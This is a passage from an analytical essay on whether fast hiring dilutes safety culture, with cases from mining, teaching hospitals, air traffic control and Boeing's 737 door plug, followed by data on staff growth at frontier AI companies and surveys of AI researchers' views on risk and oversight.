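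The study only partly separates the effect of hiring new workers from the effect of driving workers harder. Workers with less than six months at the mine suffered 22% of all injuries and, on a rough calculation from the table, account for nearly half of the increase. The rest happened to people who had been there longer, so inexperience can't explain the whole increase. But these are counts of injuries, not rates, and the study had no record of how many hours each group worked. Hours per worker rose by about 1%, which could by itself account for a 0.5% rise in injuries among experienced miners, even if they took no less care.

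Other results in the study give stronger evidence for pressure. Inspectors found more violations when prices were high, including more that they blamed on serious negligence by the operator. The study also covered companies that owned mines producing different metals. When the price of silver rises, a gold mine with the same owner may receive some of the extra money, but its managers have no new reason to hurry. A 10% rise in the prices of the other mines' metals was associated with about 0.2% fewer injuries. Extra money alone seems to have made mines slightly safer, so the added danger when prices were high seems to have come from the incentive to produce more.

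Coal mines have made the same trade-off in the opposite direction, giving up output for safety. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state, which leads managers to expect worse consequences from an accident. In the second year after the disaster, productivity fell by 11% and accident rates fell by between 18% and 80%, depending on the type of accident. A mine can evidently become much safer before its workforce gains experience if its managers accept lower output.

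### New doctors every July

Booms bring both newcomers and pressure, but American teaching hospitals take in newcomers on a fixed schedule. Around 1 July each year, the most senior residents (doctors in training) leave and recent medical graduates arrive. Huckman and his colleagues call this cohort turnover. It affects more than 100,000 people, according to Psychiatric News' *Data Make It Hard to Deny Medicine's "July Effect"* (2011). Each remaining class moves up a level at the same time, so nearly everyone in training has unfamiliar duties. A new intern may have the same responsibilities on the first day that the previous intern had after a full year.

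Huckman and Barro (2005), in *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*, compared monthly trends in teaching hospitals with those in hospitals that have no residents, using data from about 700 hospitals a year from 1993 to 2001. After the July changeover of residents, patients stayed longer in teaching hospitals, by about 2% according to Priceonomics. Death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, rose by about 4% at major teaching hospitals in July and August. At an average major teaching hospital, that means roughly 8 to 14 patients a year died sooner than they otherwise would have.

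Deaths did not rise significantly at hospitals with the most residents per bed, but they did at those with a middling number. Huckman and Barro found preliminary evidence that the hospitals with the most residents supervised new ones more closely, although they also considered whether those hospitals attracted abler residents. They cite another study that found no July effect in the intensive care units of 28 Ohio hospitals. Its proposed explanation was that senior doctors may supervise residents more closely when patients are very sick. Senior doctors and nurses don't change over in July, so a hospital keeps most of the people who could teach new residents. A company that doubles in a year has far fewer potential teachers for each recruit.

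A later version of the study, described in *Employee Turnover* (Roberto, 2014), added Hummy Song as an author and found that performance at major teaching hospitals began to slip several months before July, possibly because senior residents were already handing over their duties. The players in Zurich similarly contributed less as soon as they heard that newcomers were coming, although the cause may be different.

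Researchers still disagree about whether patients die as a result. Young and colleagues reviewed 39 studies in *July effect* (2011) and concluded that deaths rise and efficiency falls, but could not say by how much. The larger and better-designed studies were more likely to find harm, with deaths rising by 4% to 12% according to PulmCCM's *Beware the Ides of July*. Most of the 39 studies did not account for the level of supervision.

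A 2023 analysis by Zogg and colleagues covered 113 studies, of which 81% found no effect. The combined odds of death were 1% higher after the changeover, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 5% higher. Mark, in *The July Effect That Wasn't*, uses this to call the effect a myth, and reasonably objects that Huckman and Barro's result for deaths depends on one group of hospitals among many comparisons. Mark's point that deaths are lowest in July is weaker, because the comparison with non-teaching hospitals is meant to remove seasonal differences. The combined estimate doesn't rule out a rise of 4%. The safest conclusion is that any average effect on deaths is small, and that there is better evidence for slower work than for more deaths.

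### Replacing the air traffic controllers

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers illegally went on strike. Two days later President Reagan dismissed the more than 11,000 who had refused to return, roughly 70% of the workforce. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, staffed it with supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike and military controllers. Many of them worked six-day weeks while the FAA trained thousands of recruits.

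The newcomers' inexperience was not the only influence on safety, because the FAA also cut traffic. It initially told airlines to cancel up to half of their flights at the busiest airports, kept aircraft further apart and restricted private flying. It then relaxed the limits over the next few years as replacements qualified. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American accidents, reviewed the system late in 1981 and judged it safe, though it was worried about fatigue. Two airliners crashed in 1982, in Washington and near New Orleans, killing many people. Investigators mainly blamed ice and the crew's handling of it for the Washington crash, and a sudden change of wind for the one near New Orleans.

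This record is only partly reassuring, because collisions between airliners were already so rare that a few years without one prove little. The recruits also did not control traffic alone until they had qualified, which could take years, so experienced people handled most of the early work. The case therefore supports limiting the workload more than it shows that rapid hiring is harmless. The FAA could limit the workload because it controlled demand, much as China's regulator later did when it stopped accepting new airlines. A factory that replaces its workers while customers are waiting is less free to do so. Huckman and Barro cite research by Krueger and Mas on a Firestone tyre plant, where product quality fell during a bitter dispute in which the company replaced strikers. Krueger and Mas could not separate the effect of the replacements' inexperience from that of the workforce's anger.

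### Boeing's missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards, but they were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

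On 18 September 2023, someone at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug so that a contractor could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which lists the removed parts and triggers an inspection when workers put them back. Nobody wrote one, although a 17 September entry in the factory's tracking system included a reminder to do so if the plug had to be removed. On the evening of 19 September, someone closed the plug without its bolts, when none of the people allowed to work on doors was on duty. An inspector later signed off the area by checking the paperwork, which listed only the rivets. Investigators never learned who had opened or closed the plug.

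Supporters of the dilution view can point to the workforce's inexperience. Boeing had cut production and stopped hiring after two fatal 737 MAX crashes, and many older workers left during the pandemic. From 2022 Boeing hired quickly to raise production again, and many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The programme's head said that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from about half to 25% or 30% by the time of the investigation.

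The door team had 24 members. The most experienced had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years and thought he was the only person who could handle every type, but he was on leave for those two days. The other four members NTSB interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none had opened a plug. They had learned by shadowing colleagues, and Boeing kept no list of what each recruit had practised. By early 2023, experienced workers were reporting that the new ones needed more training. NTSB concluded that Boeing should have assessed the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce, but hadn't.

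The same events also fit the pressure view. Boeing was hiring because it wanted to return to its earlier production rate. Renton had built about 52 of these aircraft a month before 2018 and fewer than ten at the low point, and was back to 30 to 38 by the time of the accident. The accident aircraft kept moving down the production line with the rivets still unrepaired, and workers installed seats and wall panels around the unfinished area. After the accident, Boeing began requiring aircraft to reach certain milestones before moving down the line, unless managers had assessed the risk.

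Problems with removal records had also begun long before the hiring. Boeing revised its removal instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and the final version ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases where it applied. The instruction came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA between 2018 and 2023. A decade of undocumented removals, most with no visible harm, looks like the normalisation of deviance. Having a formal written rule had not helped much either, because it was too complicated for many workers to use.

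It is not known whether schedule pressure led anyone to skip the record. Several production workers told the NTSB there was pressure, but most did not consider it excessive, and none said managers had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. A few feared reprisals for raising concerns. The agency planned a wider survey of safety culture for October 2024, then abandoned it because a seven-week strike had changed conditions at the factory too much. The NTSB concluded that it could not assess whether harmful pressure had existed on the production line.

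The two explanations are partly compatible. The old instruction worked better while people who knew when to use it were around, and losing them exposed how bad it was. The NTSB found documents for 62 earlier occasions when workers had opened or removed a plug, all with a removal record. The search would have missed any undocumented opening, so this isn't strong evidence that veterans followed the rule. Boeing was also still making fewer 737s than before 2018, and its newcomers were largely replacing people it had lost. The case therefore shows the danger of losing experience at least as clearly as the danger of growth.

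### From injuries to disasters

Most of the large studies measure injuries to individual workers, which depend heavily on skill. Disasters usually require several people or safeguards to fail together, so inexperience could affect them differently. Suppose veterans miss a fault in 1% of checks and newcomers miss it in 4%. Three people picked at random check for the fault independently, and an accident happens only if all three miss it. The chance of an accident is about 1 in 340,000 in the workforce that grows by 5% a year and about 1 in 54,000 in the one that doubles. In this example, the faster growth nearly doubles the rate of individual mistakes and makes accidents about six times as likely.

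That calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, which is reasonable for lapses of skill, but a lost norm affects everyone at once. If all three inspectors believe that a completed form can replace looking at the aircraft, the second and third checks add almost nothing, however experienced the inspectors are. An experienced workforce with a bad shared habit could therefore have few injuries and still be at high risk of a disaster.

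Injuries also come to light faster than manufacturing mistakes. The door plug stayed on the aircraft for more than three months after someone closed it without its bolts, moving up a fraction of an inch with each flight. Nobody at Renton got hurt, so the mistake would not have appeared in the factory's injury figures. Most of the production workers the NTSB interviewed took "safety culture" to mean the safety of people at work, which those figures measure, rather than the safety of the aircraft.

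## How fast AI's workforce has grown and who has joined

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have hired mostly for posts that did not exist a year earlier, whereas Boeing was largely replacing people it had lost. The best figures are for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

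### Headcounts since 2023

The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (2023) reported that Anthropic had more than tripled its staff within the year. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its November 2026 IPO filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), quoted in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, gave a figure of about 2,000 on 5 February 2026. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, the engineer Calvin French-Owen (2025) recalls that OpenAI grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year after he joined.

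The last column below gives the smallest possible share of newcomers at the end of each period, which assumes that nobody left:

| Company | Period | Staff | Growth | Minimum share of newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | January to late 2023 | 150 to 275 | 83% | 45% |
| Synthesia | Start of 2023 to late 2023 | 139 to 300 | 116% | 54% |
| OpenAI | February to late 2023 | 375 to 770 | 105% | 51% |
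| OpenAI | May 2024 to mid-2025 | About 1,000 to 3,000 | 200% | 67% |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 to late 2023 | 85 to 300 | 253% | 72% |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 to end of 2024 | 300 to 940 | 213% | 68% |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to February 2026 | 940 to 2,000 | 113% | 53% |
| Anthropic | February to September 2026 | 2,000 to 5,300 | 165% | 62% |

Anthropic's staff grew 62-fold in three and three-quarter years, roughly tripling each year. The nuclear navy, the fastest-growing of the historical cases, grew by an average of about 45% a year in its first eleven years, measured in ships rather than staff.

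Anthropic tried to slow its growth in 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November that the company had grown from about 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of the year, then hired more slowly, reaching 900 to 950 over the next three months. The figure of 940 at the end of the year fits his account. But the staff doubled over the next 13 months and then grew even faster.

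At least 62% of the people at Anthropic in September 2026 had joined since early February, and at least 82% had joined since the end of 2024. If the company grew at a steady rate between the end of 2024 and February 2026, it had about 1,600 people in September 2025. People who joined over the next year would then make up about 70% of the September 2026 workforce if nobody left, or 73% if a tenth of the 1,600 did, compared with 55% in the earlier example of a workforce that doubles.

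French-Owen's tenure is a check on the OpenAI figures. After about a year, he was in the top 30% of staff by length of service. If nobody had left, about a third of the staff would have been there as long as he had, so perhaps a tenth of the earlier employees had left, though the headcounts are too approximate to be sure.

Other retention data suggest similar losses. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment records, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures imply that between about 11% and 20% leave each year. At a company that more than triples in size in a year, as Anthropic did, losing 20% rather than 11% raises the newcomers' share of staff by only about three percentage points.

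AI staffing at Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to track, because Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta do not report it separately. Their growth may also have been less steady. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but kept hiring for a new laboratory within that division.

### How few veterans there are

In the earlier example about mentors, only people with at least three years' tenure could teach recruits. Anthropic had no more than about 300 employees in September 2023, so at most 6% of its staff three years later had been there long enough to teach. Each would have had at least 12 first-year recruits to teach, twice as many as in a workforce that doubles every year.

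This probably exaggerates the shortage, since a researcher who joins Anthropic after five years at Google already has experience in the work. But they may still not know which of Anthropic's own precautions matter, or why the company adopted them.

Choosing recruits also takes experienced people's time. Between 5 February and 30 September 2026, Anthropic's staff grew by an average of 14 people a day, weekends included. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself, but no chief executive could do that at Anthropic's rate. As a result, many of the people who judge whether a candidate fits the culture are probably fairly new to it.

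### The wider field

Some of this hiring adds nobody to the field, because the companies recruit from one another. Top researchers often move between AI laboratories, which struggle to keep them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO担忧曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report.

Conference submissions give a rough idea of how fast the number of AI researchers is growing. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 12,343 main-track submissions in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025, an increase of about 32% a year. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate and a tenth left each year, about 32% of them would be newcomers. The true share is probably lower, because some of the increase comes from people submitting more papers each. But even if only a quarter were new, the field would be growing much faster than the American biodefence workforce did after 2001.

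Companies also now have more influence over what young researchers learn. Stanford University's AI Index reports that about 41% of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities went into industry in 2011, and about 71% in 2022. If employers override what people learn at university, as they did with Schein's managers, the field's norms could change even if university teaching stayed the same.

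### Pay and the 2026 share sale

Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on staff in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. That comes to about $99,000 per person per month using September's headcount, but the true figure was higher because the company had fewer people in the first half. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts it above $100,000. The cost per person must have risen during the year, because spending on staff grew more in 12 months than headcount did in the 21 months to September.

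Anthropic attributed $1.9 billion of the extra spending to pay in shares and $510 million to cash. OpenAI's pay is on a similar scale. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that the company's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

A few researchers could earn far more. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his account, and Altman had an obvious interest in portraying a rival as relying on money to recruit.

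Anthropic's share sale then made nearly all of its staff rich on paper. At the offer price of $83 a share, employees held about $232 billion, or $44 million each on average, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*. That average is misleading, because early employees hold so much of the total and some of it may belong to people who have left. Estimates in Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, give a better picture of the distribution:

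| Value of shares and options | Employees | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | About 5,100 | 96% |
| Over $10 million | Up to 2,800 | 53% |
| Over $100 million | About 600 | 11% |

The first row comes from IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026). For the last row, Fore gives a more cautious figure of at least 400. Based on these numbers, the median employee had roughly $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

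Much of the wealth comes from options, which let an employee buy shares at a price fixed when the company grants them. Cameron reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91 a share. The cheapest would have gone to people who joined early, when the company was worth far less and could easily have failed. The people who gained most are therefore weaker examples of joining for the money, and the selection view applies more to people who joined in 2026, when they could see a large share sale coming.

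For veterans, the more relevant question is whether sudden wealth changes their behavior. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Someone with $10 million in vested shares could have raised $1 million on the first day, which would make it easier to resign over a safety dispute. Unvested shares make resigning more expensive. The published totals do not separate vested from unvested shares, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

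Although staff owned so much of the company, they had little formal control over it. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that can vote only on limited matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses a majority of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. This arrangement keeps newcomers from overturning the founders' priorities by vote, but it does much less to prevent changes in everyday working habits or pressure from the founders themselves.

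### Where the recruits came from

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to help others.

The AI safety community is too small for most of the newcomers to share that background. Stephen McAleese roughly estimates that about 400 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Anthropic hired at least 3,300 people in under eight months of 2026. Even if the number of AI safety workers had doubled since McAleese's 2025 estimate and all of them had joined Anthropic, the company would have had to find a third of its recruits elsewhere.

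I think this is the clearest evidence that the mix of people has changed, but it shows their backgrounds, not how careful they are. An engineer from aviation or medicine may be stricter about procedures than someone who has spent years reading about AI catastrophes. Recruits from consumer technology may bring different habits. For example, French-Owen noticed that many of OpenAI's engineers had come from Meta and that parts of OpenAI's software resembled Meta's.

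A total headcount also mixes different jobs. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and Olson reports that the company launched more than 30 products and features in January. It presumably needed many more salespeople, product engineers and support staff. The number of people who train, test and release models may have grown much more slowly. If it rose from 800 in February to 1,200 in September (invented numbers), a third of that group would be new since February, compared with 62% of the whole company.

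If so, the risk of dilution would be much smaller than the company's total suggests. Sales staff still affect safety when they promise customers release dates that testers then have to meet, but this production pressure would be just as strong if the salespeople had been there for ten years. A breakdown of headcount and tenure by type of work would show how many of the people responsible for dangerous decisions are new. Frontier AI companies have this information in their payroll records.

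### The number of people working on AI safety

McAleese's counts imply that the number of people working on AI safety grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic grew much faster. At the start of 2023 they had about 460 employees between them, only slightly more than the number of people working on AI safety worldwide. By mid-2025 they had more than 4,000, about four times as many as worked on AI safety.

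Both companies employ safety researchers, so these groups overlap and the comparison does not show the safety share of either workforce. The comparison also depends on which jobs count as safety work. Engineers who build filters against fraud and abuse do a kind of safety work, and including them would raise the count and might change the trend.

The figures give some support to the view that growth can strengthen safety, because nearly three times as many safety staff can divide the subject among more specialists. But if the rest of the workforce grows faster, each specialist has more of other people's work to check. The view is most convincing when a field adds safety staff at least as fast as other staff, which AI does not seem to have done over these years.

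### Why people joined

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has raised the possibility that pay is changing who joins. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports that he has questioned whether newer employees come for the right reasons, and that interviewers now ask candidates to weigh the company's mission against its share price. One question is what they would do if the stock fell to zero, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).

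Amodei sees more of the recruits than any outsider, so his concern deserves some weight. But it is an impression, and founders of growing fields have often complained about newcomers. The interview question is unlikely to reveal recruits' motives, because a candidate who mainly wants the money can easily guess the right answer.

A choice that requires the candidate to give something up is better evidence. Fore (2026) reports that Amodei asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down, so some recruits evidently have other offers. One who refuses a much better-paid job probably cares about something besides pay. But Anthropic's shares were worth a great deal in 2026, and a recruit who expected the price to rise could have turned down a larger salary elsewhere for purely financial reasons.

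A first-week survey of each year's recruits, like the one suggested for physicists, would be more informative. No frontier AI company seems to have published one. A company that started now could compare its future recruits with one another, but it is too late to ask the people who joined in 2023 what they cared about when they arrived.

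## What surveys show about AI workers' attitudes to risk and oversight

Without surveys of recruits in their first week, the best evidence on attitudes comes from surveys since 2016 of thousands of AI workers, most of whom have published papers. To learn whether the hiring boom changed attitudes, researchers would have to ask the same questions several times and report the answers by the year each person entered the field. Several surveys do part of this, but none seems to do all of it.

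### Why an average can mislead

Suppose an AI company has 100 employees in 2024 and 300 in 2026, and nobody leaves. In both years it scores their concern about safety from 0 to 100, and the average falls from 80 to 67. At least three different histories would produce that result:

| What happened | Score in 2026 of people who joined by 2024 | Score of people who joined later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
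| Nobody changed, but recruits cared less | 80 | 60 | 67 |
| Everyone came to care less | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Veterans grew more worried, but recruits cared much less | 90 | 55 | 67 |

The fall is purely a cohort effect if nobody changed, and a period effect if everyone came to care less. When veterans grow more worried, the two effects work against each other, and the average can fall by 13 points even though no individual has become less careful. The two effects can also cancel out. If the veterans' score rises to 90 and the recruits score 75, the average stays at 80.

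Splitting one survey by year of entry would help, but people who joined later have also had less time to learn the norm. If recruits score 60 and people with three years' tenure score 80, the recruits may differ from those who joined earlier, or everyone may start at 60 and learn. A second survey three years later could show which explanation is right, because recruits who were only inexperienced should have caught up by then. It would also have to include people who had left, since the most worried may be the first to resign.

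### Priority for safety research since 2016

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which emails people who have published at leading AI conferences. Almost all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeat those from 2016 and 2022. In 2019, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed authors from two top conferences and compared their answers with those from AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

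Both teams asked whether safety research should have a higher priority than it had at the time:

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | AI Impacts | Zhang and colleagues | AI Impacts | AI Impacts |
| Respondents | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Want safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 69% | 70% |

The share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose mostly before 2019, several years before ChatGPT and the fastest hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then hardly changed. This appears to be evidence against erosion of safety norms, at least up to 2023. The results may understate the shift in attitudes, because the question compares the ideal with current practice. Safety research was a larger field in 2023 than in 2016, so respondents who still wanted more of it were probably asking for a higher level than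 those who gave the same answer in 2016.

A modest dilution effect would also look like a flat line in surveys of this size. Suppose 69% of established researchers want more priority for safety, but only 60% of those who entered in the past year do. If newcomers make up 32% of the field, the highest estimate from conference submissions, the overall figure is 66%. That is three points lower than among established researchers, a difference about equal to the margin of error in a sample of 738.

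AI Impacts drew its 2023 respondents from six conferences and journals, up from two in 2022, so the later survey reached more researchers and different kinds of researchers.

### Faster timelines, same estimate of disaster

Researchers' views on extreme outcomes have been even steadier. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. The 2022 figure, 48%, is within that range.

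Meanwhile, researchers' expectations about timing changed sharply. In 2022 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task, and more cheaply, by 2060. Fourteen months later, in the 2023 survey, that date had moved to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and most of the change was probably a period effect, with established researchers and newcomers revising their views together. The 2023 survey also drew from a wider range of conferences, which may have contributed.

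It's a little odd that the estimated chance of disaster did not rise as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a deadly global catastrophe about five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly rather than slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because society would have less time to adapt. Many of the authors AI Impacts surveyed may not have made that connection, or may simply have given the same round number.

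Probability questions are a limited measure of safety norms because researchers' estimates of danger can change independently of how carefully they work. A researcher who comes to expect faster progress may report more danger while working as carefully as before. Another may report less danger only because a new safety technique looks promising, even while becoming more careless. These estimates also don't show what either researcher would do if a test failed the day before a launch.

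AI Impacts has since run another wave of its survey. The title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers in the field were still worried. But they answered in 2024, before most of Anthropic's hiring, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon".

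### Two ways of asking about extinction

The largest recent survey seems to show far less concern. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and coded the 3,718 written answers by hand. Existential risk, the danger that AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, appeared in only 3.4% of them, or about 126 answers. The most common worries were:

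- malicious use (10.6%)
- mistaken or inappropriate use (9.9%)
- misinformation (8.8%)
- jobs (7.1%)

The University College London researchers took this as a correction to a debate dominated by extreme scenarios. They argued that most of their respondents saw AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers come mainly from how people use it. They also criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, and for asking about extinction in a way that leaves little room for other concerns.

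The two results conflict less than the dispute suggests. AI Impacts asked some of its 2023 respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction, but that misinformation is already doing harm, could name misinformation as the main worry and so count as concerned in only one of the surveys.

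The open question measures what comes to mind first, so a low figure does not mean that the other 97% dismiss the danger. The probability question has the opposite weakness, because it asks about extinction directly, and people who might never have raised it must still enter a number.

The 3% figure also depends on how the answers were coded. Karanam, the main coder, read thousands of them and acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn’t tell the full story". A separate category for alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, accounted for another 4.0% of answers. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. That is still a small minority, but three and a half times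 the headline figure.

Experts asked directly about catastrophe give much higher numbers. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. But a $100 billion financial loss was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures are weak evidence about extinction. The study also used a panel of experts rather than a sample of the AI workforce.

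One of the 24 risks was that competition to release systems would make developers more likely to release unsafe ones. The panel gave this risk a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe and expected it to be as severe as the risk from dangerous capabilities. These experts evidently took production pressure seriously, but their ratings do not show whether it has already changed anyone's standards.

The 3% figure also doesn't show whether safety norms have eroded. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group the same open question before the boom, so 3% could be a fall from 6% or a rise from 1%.

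### Who answered

O'Donovan and colleagues recruited respondents through papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of those invited. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

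With so few replies, the result depends on who answers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys probably attract people with less email and a stronger wish to be heard, "so more junior people". This is a guess, but if junior people are more likely to reply, newcomers are overrepresented in every wave, and a change in who replies could look like a change in what researchers believe.

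The answers are also over two years old, and expectations in this field once moved by 13 years in 14 months. People responded in June and July 2024, before AI systems that reason step by step became common, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out.

### Researchers' views on oversight

A few questions come closer to measuring norms, because they ask what people ought to do. In 2019, 59% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents thought machine learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it. Respondents placed high trust in scientific bodies and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and moderate trust in most Western technology companies. They trusted Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries much less. Large majorities opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons,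 though they objected less to other military uses such as logistics.

By 2024, two-thirds of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects on the world. A majority also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. These answers don't suggest that the profession rejects oversight, but they can't be compared directly with the 2019 answers because the questions differ.

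For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

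Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have thought the danger exaggerated and still considered it part of a researcher's job to worry about it. Safety norms in other fields work in roughly the same way. A chemist may think a fire very unlikely and still disapprove of a colleague who leaves a reaction unattended. A fall in the perceived danger therefore need not weaken the norm.

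### What researchers know about AI safety

Field also measured familiarity with ideas from AI safety research:

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The prediction that advanced AI will pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation | 63% |
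| Logistic regression | A standard statistical method, for comparison | 2% |

(The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which does not fit the 37% who knew at least a little about it.)

The respondents least familiar with the basic concepts were also the least concerned. Field concludes that explaining those concepts better should come first. That follows if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, but people who think the danger is remote also have little reason to read about it. People can also learn a norm of careful testing without knowing the term for any of these ideas.

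Field's results suggest that the wider field may never have learned ideas such as instrumental convergence, in which case it could not have lost them through growth. Academics made up two-thirds of the respondents who gave their occupation, and 70% of them had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Supporters of the dilution view might instead attribute the gaps in knowledge to newcomers arriving faster than they could be taught. Growth could still dilute this knowledge at a company whose founders came from the AI safety community, because those founders had it.

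### Industry and academia

If moving into well-paid company jobs makes researchers less cautious, people in industry should express less concern than those in universities. The published comparisons show only small differences:

| Question | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is the main worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) | About 3% | About 3% |
| Companies should need explicit permission to train AI on a creator's work (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 47% | 43% |
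| Catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 for strongly disagree to 5 for strongly agree (Field) | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, from 1 to 5 (Field) | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time, from 1 to 5 (Field) | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The industry respondents in Field's survey were slightly more sceptical about catastrophe but less likely to call safety work a waste of time. Neither gap means much, because the averages are consistent with an industry group of only 14 people. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed many more people in industry and found that researchers in firms more often thought the public worried too much about AI. These researchers were also more likely to name hype (7% compared with 4%) or jobs (9% compared with 7%) as their main worry.

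These similarities count against the idea that industry attracts or creates a very different kind of researcher. But the industry respondents were all researchers who publish papers, so someone who builds products at a frontier AI company and has never written a paper could not have been invited.

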